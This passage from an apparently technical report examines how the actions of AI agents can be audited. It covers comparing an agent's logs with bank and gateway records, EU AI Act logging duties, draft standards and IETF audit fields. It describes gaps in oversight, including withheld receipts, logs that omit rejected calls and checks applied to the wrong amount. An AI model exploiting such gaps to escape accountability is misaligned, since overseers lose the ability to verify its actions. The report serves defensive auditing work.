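Such accounts can still help an investigator decide where to look, but they shouldn't count as confirmation. Language models that audit other agents are bad at distinguishing an agent's own words from independent evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three models to explain what had happened in a run and to mark which of their quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of such quotations by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. A company that uses a model as an auditor should therefore use ordinary software to label who or what wrote each passage.

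### What a second record can miss

Reconciliation is harder when the records share no identifier. Suppose the agent paid a landlord 2,000 dollars twice in August, but the bookkeeper approved only one payment. An auditor who matches by amount and account will find two debits and one approval, but can't tell which payment was approved.

Sweeney, an engineer building a tool for lending credentials to agents, raised a related problem in reply to the proposed AUDIT charter. A shopper's agent may use retail sites through the shopper's own login session, and the retailer may have no way to issue separate permissions to agents. The retailer's log would then show the purchase but not whether the person or the agent made it, as in State E. Giving the agent its own login is an easy solution where the service allows it.

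Some actions, such as reading a confidential file or deleting one from the operator's computer, involve no bank, mail gateway or other outside party that could record them. Even a complete bank statement covers only one account, so it would miss payments from a second account the agent could access. Figuera acknowledges that receipts have the same limit, since an owner who finds none can't tell whether the agent did nothing or used services that don't issue them.

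Someone can also withhold existing records. If a log's operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten will still verify. Figuera suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that owners download the whole log and search it themselves, or that services post each receipt to several independent logs.

Comparing the agent's log with other records fails if the people who keep them collude, so the check depends on how independent they are. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway's log. Both groups are separate from the agent's team, but all three work for the same firm. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but a client who accuses the firm of leaking a document would have reason to want the recipient's copy of the email as well. Figuera similarly relies on the number of services involved, since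 a false record is harder to maintain if several took part in the real action. For invoice 7781, the vendor's books should show the same amount as the bank's statement.

Every additional record also exposes more private information. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier lets others follow a user's activity from one service to the next, and that even an entry containing only a digest reveals that something happened and when. Sello's receipts similarly let the public see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same token. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only the auditor can read it. Different identifiers protect the user better, but then somebody has to keep a list that connects them, and the auditor has to trust it.

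Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields the verdict requires, and that the company limit who may read it and how long it is kept. For the claim about March, the gateway would need to store the time, the recipient, the attachment's digest and the program that sent the email, but not the email's text or the document.

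## What logging rules require and what enforcement needs

Companies that run agents mostly decide for themselves which of these records to keep and for how long. The European Union's AI Act will soon limit that choice for the systems it classifies as high-risk.

### Who has to keep logs under the EU AI Act

The Act divides the work between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, an organization that uses it.

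| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Both companies must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

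The Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing loan applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for both groups. Zhao and colleagues report that the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I products.

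Article 12 would cover an agent that scored loan applicants, but the agent that pays invoice 7781 probably belongs to neither group, because paying a supplier isn't a listed use. If so, Article 12 doesn't require anyone to log the payment, and the company's records depend on its contracts, its accounting rules and its own caution.

Article 12 states what the logs are for, but it specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association that sells advice on the Act, lists the purposes: detecting risks and major changes to the system, helping the provider follow its performance after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who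 verified the result. For every other system, the Act leaves the details to standards.

### Standards that are still drafts

Two standards are meant to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, but only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal.

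Neither was finished when Smith wrote in June. According to Zhao and colleagues, ISO's project record has had ISO/IEC 24970 at stage 50.20, the final vote, since August 28, 2026. This vote normally takes eight weeks. DIN, Germany's standards body, still lists the German version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The European drafts are planned for publication on May 30 and June 14, 2027. Even if the committees meet those dates, companies with Annex III systems will have only about six months to adapt.

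*Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), contains the draft of the ISO standard that went out for comment in November 2025. The text may have changed since then. The draft lists the events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, users' requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, and human interventions. VDE's summary of the required information is mostly about errors (codes, severity, retries and recovery), but also includes timestamps and the identity of the component. The draft gives a sample data structure but doesn't impose a fixed schema.

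Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and still write logs that an auditor can't match, for the same reasons that affected the two adapters from one project. This flexibility is understandable in a standard that has to cover medical scanners as well as agents. The introduction to the ISO draft also argues that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. But comparing records from different companies automatically still requires agreement on field names and a canonical form.

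CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft of May 2026, is more specific about what the logs should establish. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction should be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent sold for making payments could pass this test even if it made a payment nobody had approved.

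The provider decides how much traceability is appropriate, based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft defines harm as injury, damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights, and property damage counts only if it could lead to one of these. Overpaying a vendor by $36,000 probably wouldn't qualify, so an operator that adopted the standard voluntarily would still have to decide for itself to treat lost money as a reason for logging.

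The European draft defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, which is stricter than how most engineers use the term. A hash-chained log that omitted a payment would still pass verification, but it would lack integrity under this definition.

### The fields that guidance for agents asks for

Two Internet-Drafts written for agents give more detailed guidance, though neither creates a legal duty. The IETF working group's draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which has replaced the July 2026 text by Kasselman and colleagues, keeps that text's list of seven minimum audit fields. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft, proposes a complete log format with twelve mandatory fields and further ones for each kind of action.

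| Detail | Kasselman and colleagues, minimum | Sharif, mandatory for a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes |
| Person or system it acts for | Yes, if there is one | No |
| Tool or resource | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | No | Digest only |
| Authorization decision | Yes | Only in a record written before the action |
| Result | No | Only in a record written afterwards |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Link to related records | Shared request identifier | Session, previous record and its digest |
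| Agent's software version | No | Yes |
| Risk state, and any withdrawal of permission | Yes | No |

The software version matters because of CEN's definition of traceability. An authority can't use the IETF minimum alone to check that the agent matched the version sold. Sharif requires the agent's version but makes the language model's name optional, so a change of model could go unrecorded if the operator kept the same version number.

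OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a ranking of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The ranking doesn't define a log format, but Zhao and colleagues note that in the second entry OWASP asks operators to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient, which the IETF minimum leaves out.

With only the IETF minimum, the log entry for invoice 7781 might look like this:

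```
agent:        books-agent.example.com
acting for:   bookkeeper
tool:         payment.release
action:       release payment, allowed
time:         2026-08-20T14:02:11Z, request 5f1c
risk state:   normal
withdrawals:  none
```

This entry would be the same if the agent had paid 40,000 dollars or had paid a different account. An auditor can learn from it that the agent used the payment tool with permission, but can't check the payment against the bookkeeper's approval or a spending limit. A bank statement can supply the missing amount, but if the agent had emailed a document to the wrong person, there might be no outside record.

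The draft doesn't forbid logging the arguments, and a careful reader could take "action requested" to include them. It also describes transaction tokens, which are short-lived permissions that can include a payment's amount and become invalid if someone changes it. A company that uses these tokens already has the amount available in its software and could log it with little effort. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding the arguments to the minimum, which seems an easy improvement.

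Sharif's format would record a digest of the arguments instead of the amount and recipient. If someone raised the amount from 4,000 to 40,000 dollars, the digest would change, so an auditor who had kept the approved call would notice. But the digest wouldn't show whether the amount had changed or just a space in the memo. Sharif requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme for linking records but doesn't say how to write out the arguments before hashing, so two programs could produce different digests for identical calls.

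Sharif also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. Operators who need them must keep them in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's identifier. An investigator then depends on that system, but Sharif's recommendation to retain records for twelve months applies to the audit trail. If the operator cleared the second system after thirty days, the log would still verify for the rest of the year, but an investigator couldn't use it to find out how much the agent had paid.

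### When the rule is applied to the wrong record

Suppose a company has told its regulator that a person approves every payment above $10,000. Its software checks a proposed payment of $4,000 and lets it through without asking anyone. Another program then changes the amount to $40,000, and the bank pays it. The company can produce an accurate log showing that the check ran and passed, even though the payment broke the rule.

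CouchDB and Log4j both failed by checking one interpretation of their input and acting on another. In both cases the rule was the software's own, and no regulator was trying to enforce it.

The closest example involving outside enforcement is the mismatch at Let's Encrypt in 2023, although the enforcers were mainly browser makers. Under their rules, a precertificate already counted as proof of a certificate, so Let's Encrypt couldn't argue about which document was the real one. Article 12 has no comparable rule for an approval and a payment that don't match. A regulator or a customer could write one stating that the limit applies to the amount the bank debits, whatever the agent's log contains.

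### When nobody can tell which company was responsible

The logging duties in Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the agent's provider or deployer controls. The payment service and the bank are usually neither, so these articles don't require them to keep logs. Banks have to keep records under other laws, but a small online service that an agent uses may not have to.

Suppose the payment amount changed from 4,000 to 40,000 dollars somewhere between the agent's operator and the payment service. If both companies logged only "payment requested, allowed", their logs would match and would fit either company's version of events. The bank statement would show the overpayment but not who caused it. If both had logged the amounts they received and sent, an investigator could look for the first record that contains 40,000. If the logs disagreed about what passed between the companies, a much narrower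 dispute would remain.

The business-class ticket in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's individual IETF draft and the unexplained fourth email that Zhao and colleagues describe are invented examples of this problem. Neither is evidence that a real claim has failed for lack of records. Zhao and colleagues leave responsibility along chains of agents to future work, and they warn that finding that an agent broke a policy doesn't decide who is legally liable.

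The Bybit theft crossed company boundaries, though it didn't involve an agent. Investigators could assign responsibility, but they relied on cached copies of the altered page, which nobody had set out to keep as evidence.

### When incidents are miscounted or reported late

Even an honest company can miscount its agent's actions if it doesn't know what each record represents. Sharif's rules for high-risk systems require one record before each payment and another afterwards. Both have an "outcome" field, but in the first record "success" means that the system allowed the payment, while in the second it means that the payment went through. Someone who counted the records marked "success" would count each completed payment twice. Another field shows whether a record was made before or after the payment, so the mistake is easy to avoid for anyone who knows about that field.

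Retries cause similar errors, because a count of Model Context Protocol requests would include both the original call and its repeat. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent's records often omitted rejected calls, so a safety team that used those records to count how often a model attempted something forbidden could get a number that was too low.

Nobody knows how many logins, if any, attackers forged through the ruby-saml flaws of 2025. These software cases make it plausible that agent actions could be miscounted, but none of them involved a wrong figure in a report to a regulator.

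Late discovery can delay the legal deadline for reporting an incident. Article 73 of the AI Act generally requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. If the approval and the payment are in separate logs that nobody compares, the 15 days may not begin for months. By then, the required logs may be gone. An operator that kept them for exactly six months could delete the entry for an August 20 payment on February 20, before an annual audit in March.

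A routine comparison can prevent such delays. The outside monitor in the Let's Encrypt case raised the alarm within minutes because its checks ran automatically.

### Cost, privacy and paperwork

The ISO draft concedes that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. For short records, storage is cheap. The format that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested takes 512 bytes per event. An agent making 200 calls a minute, day and night, would produce about 52 million events in six months:

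```
200 × 60 × 24 × 182 = 52,416,000 events
52,416,000 × 512 bytes ≈ 27 gigabytes
```

That fits on a phone, but saving a one-megabyte copy of a web page with each step, as an investigator of browser actions would want, would bring the total to about 52 terabytes. An operator can reduce this by saving the page only for steps that spend money, send something out or delete something. Staff time is probably a larger expense, since someone has to define the fields, investigate mismatches and adjust the comparison rules until most alarms are worth reading. An operator can reasonably spend that time on an agent that pays invoices and log much less for one that looks up the weather.

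Personal data is a harder problem, because auditors often need the details that customers want kept private. A log of every recipient and memo could reveal who is receiving medical treatment or owes money. Sharif proposes storing digests instead, and says nobody can reverse them. But as with account numbers, anyone can guess a predictable value and check it against the digest. In the same draft, Sharif tells companies to treat hashed personal data as personal data when a customer asks for erasure, which is the safer view.

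A company can instead keep the amount and recipient in readable form but encrypt them, let only auditors decrypt them, and delete them on a fixed date. This gives an investigator more information than a digest would, but it also creates a store of sensitive data that someone might steal. Access rules matter as much as the choice of fields. According to VDE, the ISO draft lets outsiders have logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will keep the logs confidential, store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them. Kasselman and colleagues add the precaution of logging a token's identifier or digest instead of the token itself, since anyone who copied a working token from the log might be able to use it.

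Detailed rules can also lead companies to fill in fields without making the records useful. Sharif's draft, which includes a checklist for complying with the AI Act, shows how easily this could happen. The version of August 19, 2026 still gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's start date, although the July amendment had changed it. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems. These mistakes don't affect the log format, but a company could complete every item on such a list and still misunderstand its duties.

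Human oversight can have the same problem. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either ability. A company could comply with a rule to log every approval even if its reviewer clicked "approve" forty times in one minute.

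Having inspectors test whether the records work is a better remedy than requiring fewer fields, because a company can fill in a short form just as thoughtlessly as a long one. An inspector could choose twenty debits from the bank statement, without warning the company which ones, and ask for the approval, the arguments sent and the policy in force for each. If the company can't produce them for invoice 7781, its certificates and checklists shouldn't count for much.
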